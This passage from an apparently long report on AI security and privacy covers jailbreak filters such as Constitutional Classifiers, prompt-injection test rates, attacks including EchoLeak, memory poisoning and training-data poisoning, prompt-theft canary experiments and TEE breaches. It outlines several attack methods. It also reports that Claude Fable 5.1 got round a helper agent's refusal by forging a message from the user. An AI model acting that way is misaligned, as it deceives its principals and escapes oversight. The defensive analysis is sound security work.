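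Catching all 100 attacks instead of 99 would hardly change these numbers. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05 per cent would leave 500 false alarms, and about one alarm in six would be real. But if the operator cuts the rate by raising the filter's threshold, the filter will miss more attacks.

Many operators instead add a second, more expensive check that examines only the flagged requests. If this check recognises 95 per cent of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the false alarms, about 94 attacks and 100 harmless requests remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. Because the second check runs on only 0.5 per cent of the traffic, it adds about a quarter to the total cost of filtering even if it costs 50 times as much per request as the first. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. A second check that makes the same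 mistakes as the first would confirm most of the false alarms.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on a filter of this kind. It built Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, describes how written rules produce the training data:

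1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of the kinds of content to block and to allow. It might allow questions about household chemicals and forbid questions about making nerve agents.
2. A language model writes many example prompts and answers for each kind.
3. Software varies the examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
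4. The developers add a large pool of harmless text and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

When a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the model midway.

In Anthropic's test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86 per cent succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4 per cent against the protected one. The protection increased computing by 23.7 per cent and, according to Anthropic, caused the refusal of a further 0.38 per cent of harmless queries, or about 3,800 in every million. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also describes an earlier prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless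 requests to be practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved system for a week. Participants had to get it to answer eight forbidden questions. Four people succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. Unlike the synthetic test, which averaged results over prepared prompts, the challenge showed that at least one determined person could get through within days.

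### Making the filter cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past the 2025 design. Some scattered a forbidden question through a long, harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble it, which defeated the check on prompts. Others had the model answer in agreed code words, so an answer about chemicals seemed to be about something innocent. The output classifier could not interpret such an answer without the prompt.

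These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but 49 per cent under one such attack and 32.3 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

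Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better than the two separate classifiers but used 50 per cent more compute. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it and sent it only the exchanges that this first classifier flagged, about 10 per cent of traffic.

The final version replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a language model writes, each of its layers computes many numbers. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. It averages its estimates over recent tokens so that one odd word does not produce a high score. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. If the probe's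 score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The second check is useful because the two methods tended to make different mistakes.

The theorem by Ball and colleagues about fast filters also does not apply to the probe, because the theorem assumes that the filter's makers cannot look inside the model. A probe can use what the model computes, including the contents of a time-lock puzzle, but it is a simple weighted sum and is not guaranteed to detect a hidden request.

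Paid testers attacked all four designs. In the table, an attack counts as high-risk if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost compared with the first design | High-risk attacks found | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
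| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design clearly uses less compute than the first. If the first adds about 24 per cent to the compute needed to run the model, the last would add less than 1 per cent. The improvement in security is less certain because the comparison rests on a single success in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, the testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk attacks in that many attempts, and there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The testers found no universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs, but experts working outside the paid programme found some for the third, with substantial effort and automated tools.

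Cunningham and colleagues compare the last design's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 system's 0.38 per cent. Most of that improvement came before the new architecture, since their own version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of requests. The 0.05 per cent comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the filter scored real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier. At a million requests a day, these rates would mean 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The refusals may include real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05 per cent.

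### What happens to a blocked request

An operator can send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for approved organisations, with stricter filters on Fable. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), requests that Fable's filters block go to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Researchers with a legitimate need can apply for access to Mythos.

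This reduces the harm of a false alarm, since a student with an innocent biology question still gets an answer. In early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the filters blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer filters are equally robust. The drop in blocked requests cannot confirm this, because a filter that let more attacks through would also block fewer requests.

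The balance can move the other way too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

When a misuse filter sends requests to an older model, it can weaken the defence against prompt injection. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection against coding agents, whose work often triggers the cybersecurity filter. In one test, the older Opus 4.8 handled 95 per cent of the requests that received a valid response because the filter had sent them there, and 9.77 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

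The protected model may also work around a filter itself. Anthropic monitored internal use and found that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in less than 0.01 per cent of completions. In one case, a helper agent refused to post a code review without an order from the user, so Fable 5.1 started a new helper with a message written as if it came from the user. A filter that relies on a statement of who authorised an action needs to check it against a record the model cannot write to.

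### Published rates for browsing agents

An agent that uses a web browser reads pages that anyone can write, and it may be logged in to its user's accounts. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 simulated browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic tested the agent with and without its strongest safeguards, called auto mode. In auto mode, probes inspect web pages and other tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. The table compares this test with others in the same report, which used an automated attacker called Shade from the security company Gray Swan. The only safeguards in those tests were the probes.

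| Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |
| Other programs on a computer screen | 200 in each of 14 | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 in each of 40 | 9.26%, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 in each of 40 | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |

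In the last row, the safeguards stopped most of the newer attacker's attempts, but by trying repeatedly the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and real attackers risk discovery with every attempt.

The browser result is more encouraging, since no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. Even so, an attacker might be able to break up to about 2.7 per cent of similar scenarios, at 95 per cent confidence. The attacks were also fixed in advance and aimed at a different model, so an attacker who could adapt to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards might do better.

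Earlier tests of Anthropic's Chrome extension used an adaptive attacker, which Anthropic describes as trying and combining many techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that 1 per cent of its attacks succeeded, which is still a meaningful risk.

The closest comparable figures for Google and OpenAI come from a Gray Swan benchmark developed with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. It covers coding, tools and computer screens, and estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. In the September results, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, scored 9.2 per cent. Most of the others scored between 24 and 53 per cent. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July results of 20.0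 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

By September Opus 5's score had risen to 4.8 per cent. Gray Swan's benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in the meantime, and requests could now pass to an older model, so scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparisons. Claude ran without its special protections against injection, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

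A single overall rate can hide large differences between environments, as the table above shows. VentureBeat observed that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 separated its results by type of environment, while other developers' reports did not. Anthropic's section on prompt injection gives no false positive rate for its probes or for auto mode, so readers cannot tell how often they interrupt harmless work. Such interruptions were a serious drawback of PIGuard in the laboratory. All of the published rates come from simulated tasks, so they do not measure how many injections reach real users.

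Outside researchers have had more success against the products people use. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsing tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, mostly through calendar invitations, e-mails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the researchers made Anthropic's extension send phishing e-mails without the user's knowledge. They had the most difficulty with Google's Gemini in Chrome, and Google was the only company to fix every flaw they reported. Perplexity fixed one that had allowed a calendar invitation to take over a computer. The demonstrations show that a skilled attacker can find a working method outside the scenarios the developer chose, but they include no success rates, so they do not contradict Anthropic's low ones.

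### A malicious e-mail to Copilot

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's e-mails and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an e-mail. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail as background material and follow the instructions in it. Its answer could then include a web address containing confidential information, which the employee's browser would send to the attacker by opening the address automatically.

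Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections let through an e-mail that read like ordinary business instructions to a person and did not mention Copilot or AI. The researchers also exploited gaps in the protections that removed outside links and restricted which sites the browser could contact.

Copilot could reveal only what that employee was allowed to read, which limited the possible harm. The researchers reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft said it had not affected any customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

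### Four attacks on agents in July 2026

In July 2026, four groups of researchers published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first, on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Researchers at Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar.

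A filter for malicious text would have found none, because the model received one of Anthropic's own prepared tasks. The forged click could start only nine such tasks, which limited the damage. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the reading then happened silently. The remedy is an ordinary software check that the click is real.

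Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a summary in a Russian newspaper, covers the other three:

- An e-mail persuades an agent to save false instructions in its long-term memory, and the agent follows them in later tasks. A filter has its best chance when the e-mail arrives. Afterwards the instructions look like the agent's own notes, unless the system records where each note came from.
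- Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious training examples can make a model write insecure code, even for new tasks, while it otherwise appears to work normally. The programmer's request is innocent, so an input filter has nothing to catch. Protection has to come from checks on the training data and on the finished code.
- PromptArmor studied connectors, which link an agent to outside services. Their suppliers often add functions without the user's control, so a connector that was safe when the user approved it may later allow more. A filter on text does not look at this change. The system would need to ask for approval again whenever a connector gains a new function.

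The researchers linked these attacks to what is sometimes called the lethal trifecta, in which an agent can read private data, receives untrusted material and can send information out. This fits the attacks on memory and connectors well but the poisoned model less well, because insecure code does harm even if the agent that wrote it has no access to private data.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

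Security agencies and AI companies now largely agree that filters will not eliminate prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to prevent it completely, because language models do not separate instructions from data, and advised designers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. OpenAI also acknowledged that month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

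The Decoder's headline is more hopeful because Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Two months later, in Anthropic's newer set of 110 scenarios, 2.09 per cent of attacks on the same model succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them. Attacks have become much harder, but their success rate still depends on the scenarios and on protections outside the model.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, drew a similar conclusion after about 6,000 attempts to inject instructions into one public assistant had failed. He accepted that training models against injection seems effective, but would still not use such a model where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent and equally good, 6,000 failures would imply a success rate below about 0.05 per cent, but they are weak evidence of how a more skilled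 attacker would do.

Alongside its classifiers, Microsoft has developed FIDES, which, like CaMeL, tracks where information comes from and enforces fixed rules about where it may go. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft designed it to prevent indirect injection deterministically. Like the monitors described earlier, it can rule out certain actions, but it cannot guarantee that a summary of a misleading web page is true.

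### Attacks that nobody counts

An operator's records show only the attacks that its filter caught, because missed attacks look like ordinary requests. A filter that stops 99 attacks in a day may have caught 99 per cent of 100 attacks or 10 per cent of 990, and the records would be identical. Better detection also makes attacks appear more common, since more of them are counted.

Complaints and later investigations reveal some of the missing cases, but often only after the harm is done. A poisoned memory may cause trouble weeks after the e-mail that planted it, and the victim of a silent data theft may never notice it.

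Operators can look for missed attacks by reviewing a random sample of accepted requests, if they have stored them. If a service misses one attack in a million requests, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of containing it. If it misses 891, the sample will contain about nine, which reviewers may notice if they recognise them as attacks. Operators can also add known attacks to their own traffic and count how many the filter stops. This measures the catch rate for those attacks, but real attackers may use others.

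## Privacy protections in live services

### Private training on phones

Google trains the next-word suggestion models in its keyboard app, Gboard, with federated learning and DP. A phone takes part while it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. It trains the current model briefly on text typed on that phone, clips the resulting update to a maximum length and sends it to Google. The server sums the updates from many phones, adds noise and uses the result to improve the model. The phone clips its whole update, however many messages went into it, so the unit of privacy is everything one device contributes to the training run, and someone with two phones counts as two units.

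The server has to use whichever phones are charging, so it cannot pick them at random, and privacy accounting that relies on randomly drawn batches does not apply. Google instead limits how often each phone can take part and adds noise in each round that partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds, which keeps the total error small.

*Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) reports ε = 4.79 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for Google's English keyboard. Those values alone would limit a membership inference attack to a true positive rate of about 12 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Google's noise is Gaussian, so the tighter limit from μ applies, which is about 1 per cent. This is lower than the 1.5 per cent limit for training with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, despite the keyboard's larger ε, because its δ is so much smaller.

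As with DP-SGD, the guarantee does not protect users from whoever adds the noise, which here is Google. Users have to trust Google to add the noise and not to examine their individual updates, unless secure aggregation hides those updates.

Apple has often used the opposite arrangement, called local DP, in which each phone adds noise before sending data. The clinic's drug survey worked this way, since each patient randomised her own answer. Nobody has to trust the collector, but the statistics are much less accurate. If a million people answered that survey, the estimated number who had taken the drug would typically be off by about 870. A trusted clinic that collected honest answers and added noise once, to the total, could offer the same ε of 1.1 with a typical error of about one person.

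Apple's 2017 technical overview lists an ε of 4 for emoji statistics, with a limit of one report per phone per day. That ε covers a single report, so a person whose phone reports every day for 30 days has a total ε of 120 by simple addition. According to Khavkin and Toch, Apple uses ε = 1 and δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to choose the key photos that its Photos app shows in Memories and Places. Comparing the two ε values requires knowing how many contributions each covers.

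### How organisations choose ε

Khavkin and Toch compared 140 commercial and governmental uses of differential privacy with academic research. For organisations that collect data continuously, they converted the privacy guarantee to a daily ε where possible. They left the guarantees for one-off releases, such as a census, as published.

| Setting | Median ε | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2.7 | 7.5 |
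| Governments and non-profit bodies | 5.8 | 13.7 |
| Academic research | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Values of ε vary much more in industry than in research, and more among governments than among companies. One record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 1.1 at the academic median, about 15 at the company median and about 330 at the government median. A typical academic result therefore describes a system with stronger privacy and lower accuracy than the products people use. The experiments on private language models, with ε mostly between 2 and 16, are closer to commercial practice. The medians are rough guides at best, because some of the underlying values are daily and grow with time, while others cover a single release.

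Organisations gave very different reasons for their choice of ε. Some followed common practice or a regulation, some raised it until the results were accurate enough, and some picked a value arbitrarily. Khavkin and Toch also found that companies disclose too little about their settings. They support a proposal by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues for an "Epsilon Registry", a shared public record of such choices.

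NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) helps show what such a record would need. It arranges the parts of a privacy claim in a pyramid, in which each level depends on those below it. The top holds ε and the unit of privacy. The middle concerns the algorithm, including whether the code implements it correctly and whether the results are still useful. The base covers how much raw data the organisation collects, who can see it and how well the organisation guards it. An ε of 1 does little to protect a patient if an intruder can copy her file from the hospital's disk.

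A company that says only "we use differential privacy" gives readers very little information about its privacy protections. A useful description of Google's English keyboard would give ε and δ and explain that they cover everything one device contributed to one training run. It would also explain that the typed text stays on the phone while Google's server adds the noise, and identify any data outside the guarantee, such as public text used for pretraining.

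### One secret for each request

A guarantee about training does not cover the prompts that people send to the finished model. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, tested what happens to those prompts and reported the results on 19 November 2026 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Between July and November, his team sent AI services about two million prompts containing canaries, which were unique web links and fake credentials, including access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. No legitimate system had any reason to use them, so a visit to a link or an attempt to log in showed that a person or program had read the prompt.

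Researchers can trace a leak if they put a different fake key in every request. If a stranger later uses one of the keys, the researchers can look up when they sent it, to which service, for which model and with which privacy settings. If they had sent the same key to ten companies, any of the ten could have leaked it.

Researchers can learn more from several stolen keys than from one. If they sent all the keys within the same few hours, the thief probably had access during those hours. If some keys came from requests that the provider rejected before running a model, the thief must have copied the traffic near the point where it arrived. Keys from two providers that turn up on one computer suggest a single thief. The method identifies a leaked request with certainty, but a request may pass through several companies, and the researchers then have to compare different routes to find out which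 company leaked it.

### What happened to the baited prompts

Moore's team found signs of compromise at three companies that host AI models, and the earliest breach began in mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest case, the thief obtained about 200 AWS keys that the team had sent to one provider, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. Every request from those periods leaked, including some that the provider had rejected, so the thief was copying traffic as it came in. Real customers' prompts passed through the same servers and almost certainly leaked too.

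The attacker tried some of the keys within hours. Over tens of thousands of calls to AWS, the attacker listed storage folders, searched for stored passwords and tried to create user accounts that would keep working after the owner cancelled the key. Secrets from two of the three providers turned up on a single rented server, which suggests that the same attacker had broken into both.

Other leaks required no break-in. Some sellers on an online marketplace for AI computing offered models at the lowest prices and used ordinary request logging to collect whatever customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. The same person tested several planted AWS keys, one of which the researchers had sent through a different intermediary. That intermediary had been forwarding some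 of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and also found several hundred unidentified systems and a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

The remaining findings concern providers that kept or passed on data despite a customer's settings. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, fetched the links from more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention, so these settings evidently gave no protection there. The same program also fetched links from prompts sent to American hosting companies that offer the lab's models, so those prompts had reached the lab.

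In one case, somebody posted a secret link from the researchers' prompt in a workplace chat on Feishu, a Chinese messaging service, 24 days after the researchers had sent the prompt. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had by then disclosed the first eight characters of the link to the provider, so the person who posted it could have been investigating that report. But the post contained the whole link, which could only have come from a stored copy of the prompt.

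### What a retention promise covers

Zero data retention depends on a contractual promise rather than cryptography. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes this promise to eligible business customers. Suppliers differ in whether they offer it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models.

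A promise of zero retention, even an honest one, binds only the company that makes it. A clinic might choose zero retention in its account with a router, an intermediary such as OpenRouter. The router then has to select a host that offers the same terms, and that host must not pass the prompt to anyone else. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Zero retention also does not protect against an intruder who copies prompts as they arrive, before the company can delete them.

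OpenRouter, the router involved, said that nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three providers, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses where it sends requests for particular models), some as a precaution, and notified customers who might have been affected. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, it will use canaries itself to check where requests go, and an endpoint will have to pass validation before it regains the label.

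Accounts conflict over which companies OpenRouter removed. Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. ENTER.CO's Spanish-language article *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* lists Together AI, Phala and Novita, and says that Atlas Cloud withdrew its models voluntarily. Andrew Miller, who audits private AI services as a volunteer, writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that the companies were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

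The companies' own disclosures, as ENTER.CO summarises them, describe three quite different failures:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker compromised a server that was processing requests from OpenRouter.
- Novita had set up its routing wrongly, so that some requests for MiniMax's models went to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

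Neither an input filter nor a better model would have prevented any of these three cases. A company that stored no prompts would have had no samples to lose in the first case but would still have been exposed to the other two.

### What the experiment could not detect

The experiment can prove that a leak happened, but not that a provider is safe. A canary reveals a reader only if the reader uses it, so a thief who copies prompts to study a company's plans and ignores the passwords in them will go undetected. Some canaries are also stronger evidence than others. An attempt to log in with a stolen key is hard to explain innocently, but an automatic program may open a link for ordinary reasons. The Hacker News reports that one large American provider was still fetching a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. This shows that the provider had kept the link, but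 not that anyone there had read the prompt.

The sample also limits how far the findings apply to large providers used directly. The confirmed thefts occurred at hosting companies and resellers, many of which compete on price and receive requests through intermediaries. A clinic that contracts directly with one of the biggest AI companies sends its prompts through fewer places where somebody could copy them. Such a company may still have leaks that are too rare for such a test to detect. If a researcher sends it 10,000 canaries and none comes back, the researcher can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3 requests in 10,000 leak. This estimate also assumes that every thief uses what he finds and that the test requests resemble real ones.

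Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly stresses that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Moore recommends going directly to a leading provider, running a model on one's own machines, or choosing a router carefully and testing whether its privacy settings change where requests go. He also suggests software that removes known kinds of credential from prompts before they are sent. This would have protected the keys in this experiment, but it would do little for a clinic, because it would not detect a patient's description of her symptoms.

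### Services that run models in trusted hardware

Some companies now offer a TEE in place of the retention promise, so that customers can check what the server does with their text. Apple introduced the best-known service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It handles requests too demanding for a model on the phone. Apple runs it on servers with its own chips and says they keep nothing after answering. Apple records the approved server software in a public log and publishes copies for researchers to examine. The phone checks a server's certificate before sending a request, and encrypts the request only to servers whose software appears in the log.

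Apple makes the phones, chips and software and also operates the servers, so a customer relies on one company for everything. The log reduces that dependence somewhat, because to run software that copied prompts, Apple would have to either publish it, where researchers could find it, or tamper with the hardware that issues the certificates.

In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added a similar protection to its Model Vault, which gives each business customer a separate installation. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a protected virtual machine that runs on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Customers currently pay nothing extra for the protection. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm that it does not log or export data. Until then, outsiders can check whether the software's fingerprint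 matches the approved one but cannot fully examine the software itself.

Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the check happens only when the machine starts or on every request. A check at start-up shows that the machine began with the right software. A fresh report for each request also shows that the answer did not come from another machine. Neither would expose an intruder who takes over the approved program while it is running.

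Cohere also claims that nobody, including the cloud provider, can see customer data. AMD and Intel don't promise this much for their chips. Their guarantees exclude physical attacks, and the cloud provider's staff can reach the motherboard. Still, the service removes the easiest ways for administrators to read prompts. Kerner links demand for such products to a dispute over data retention, in which Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after it changed its retention policy.

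OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of these disputes, have also worked on the technique. OpenAI's white paper describes Private Safety Processing, its system for detecting misuse without retaining prompts, and Anthropic's describes confidential inference in trusted virtual machines. According to Miller, OpenAI later said, in November 2026, that it was testing private inference. The designs in the white papers protect customers only when the provider uses them for customers' requests and lets customers check the certificates.

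### Phala's bypass mode

Phala, one of the companies in the OpenRouter affair, sells only TEE-based services. An attacker compromised its server for one of DeepSeek's models on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November, according to a Phala statement reported by ENTER.CO. The attacker also obtained credentials from the affected virtual machines.

Miller says the hardware did not stop the attack because the server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers test the software without the full protection. The attacker also needed a way into systems outside the TEE, and found it in Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported that some of Phala's production traffic was passing through software in bypass mode.

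A client that checks certificates before sending data should be able to refuse such a server, if the certificate records the mode. But many of Phala's requests came through OpenRouter, and a person using an application built on a router rarely has a certificate to check. OpenRouter sent Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November, and none afterwards.

### The attack on NEAR AI

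NEAR AI, which also runs models in TEEs, suffered an attack in the same month with the protection switched on. The attacker exploited flaws in SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models on a server, and in NEAR AI's own software. Miller's account gives the steps:

1. SGLang has an administrative function for replacing a model's parameters. It unpacks the data it receives in a way that can turn them into running code.
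2. An administrator's password is supposed to guard this function, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one.
3. NEAR AI's proxy, the program that receives requests from outside, should have blocked any request for the function. A flaw let one through.
4. The attacker's code then ran inside the TEE, where prompts have to be readable.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded the names and e-mail addresses of about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents, which ran on an older system without a TEE. Logs exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored conversations in its Private Chat product.

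The company fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced its credentials and notified the people whose accounts or agents the attacker had reached. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) points out that the company had not said whether it had also contacted people whose requests passed through the server that day. It also had not said whether the affected server handled any chats from Leo, the Brave web browser's assistant, which runs some of its chats in a TEE at NEAR AI.

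### Broken guarantees and guarantees not in force

The two incidents look alike to a customer whose prompt has leaked, but they call for different remedies. At Phala, the guarantee was not in force, and the remedy is to check that it is before every use. The equivalent mistake in private training is to shuffle the examples and then publish an ε calculated for independent sampling.

The attack on NEAR AI did not break the hardware's guarantee, which does not cover flaws in the program inside the TEE. But customers had been promised something broader, that their chats would stay private even from the company, and this depended on the program as well as the chip. A provider in that position needs to fix the software and keep as little of it as possible inside the TEE.

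A guarantee is broken when its conditions hold and the data leak anyway. The software attack that extracts the root secret of AMD's Milan processors is a clear example, because it does not need the physical access that AMD's guarantee excludes. Customers can do little about such a flaw until the maker repairs or replaces the chip. The two incidents in November are evidence of poor operation and faulty programs, not of weak hardware, because neither broke a guarantee in this way.

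Miller notes that providers with TEEs are overrepresented in the OpenRouter affair, since together they handle at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens. Only three companies were removed, so chance could easily explain this. But the incidents show that a provider's use of TEEs is a poor guide to how well it runs the rest of its systems.

### What volunteer audits caught and missed

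Volunteers do most of the work of examining the code behind the fingerprints of private AI services. Miller knows of one professional audit, by zkSecurity in 2025, of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and part of the Venice service rely on. He found no private inference provider that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in these systems.

The volunteers came close to preventing the attack on NEAR AI. A company called teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, reviewed every version of the service's server software from July onwards. In August it reported that SGLang's administrative functions required no password. In September it added that only NEAR AI's proxy protected them from access over the internet. It did not notice that one of the functions could run code, or that the proxy had a flaw. Each weakness it reported seemed harmless while the next barrier held, and NEAR AI's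 configuration still had no password when the attack came in November.

Reviewers also missed a flaw at Venice, which resells other providers' models and advertises end-to-end encryption for some of them. When a user sends an encrypted question, their device also sends a key that the protected machine uses to encrypt the answer. This key travels outside the encryption, in a part of the request that Venice's server always rewrites. An employee or an intruder on that server could therefore replace the user's key with their own, and the protected machine would encrypt the answer for them instead of the user. The machine's certificate would still be valid because its software would be doing what its published code specifies.

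A security researcher who writes as KTibow reported this flaw in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed it. According to KTibow, a man-in-the-middle attacker could also add an instruction to repeat everything said so far, to obtain the user's side of the conversation as well as the answer.

The reviewers could find weaknesses only because the code was public, which meant attackers could find them too. Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's summarising feature before launch, when Meta could still fix the gaps it found. The volunteers, however, reviewed services already handling customers' prompts, so anyone who read the same code could exploit a flaw that the volunteers missed or that nobody fixed after they reported it.

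## Where the two defences help or hinder each other

Input filters need access to what people send, while private services try to stop anyone at the provider from reading it. The two defences conflict most when a provider screens for misuse. Elsewhere they support each other, and one uses mathematics developed for the other.

### Privacy noise against altered inputs

The proof behind differential privacy also works when the data is a single image and the change is a small alteration to its pixels. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used this in 2018 to build PixelDP, the defence that led to randomised smoothing. PixelDP adds random noise near the start of a neural network. The later layers only post-process the noisy values, so a limit on how much the alteration can change the distribution of those values also holds for the final scores, however large the network is.

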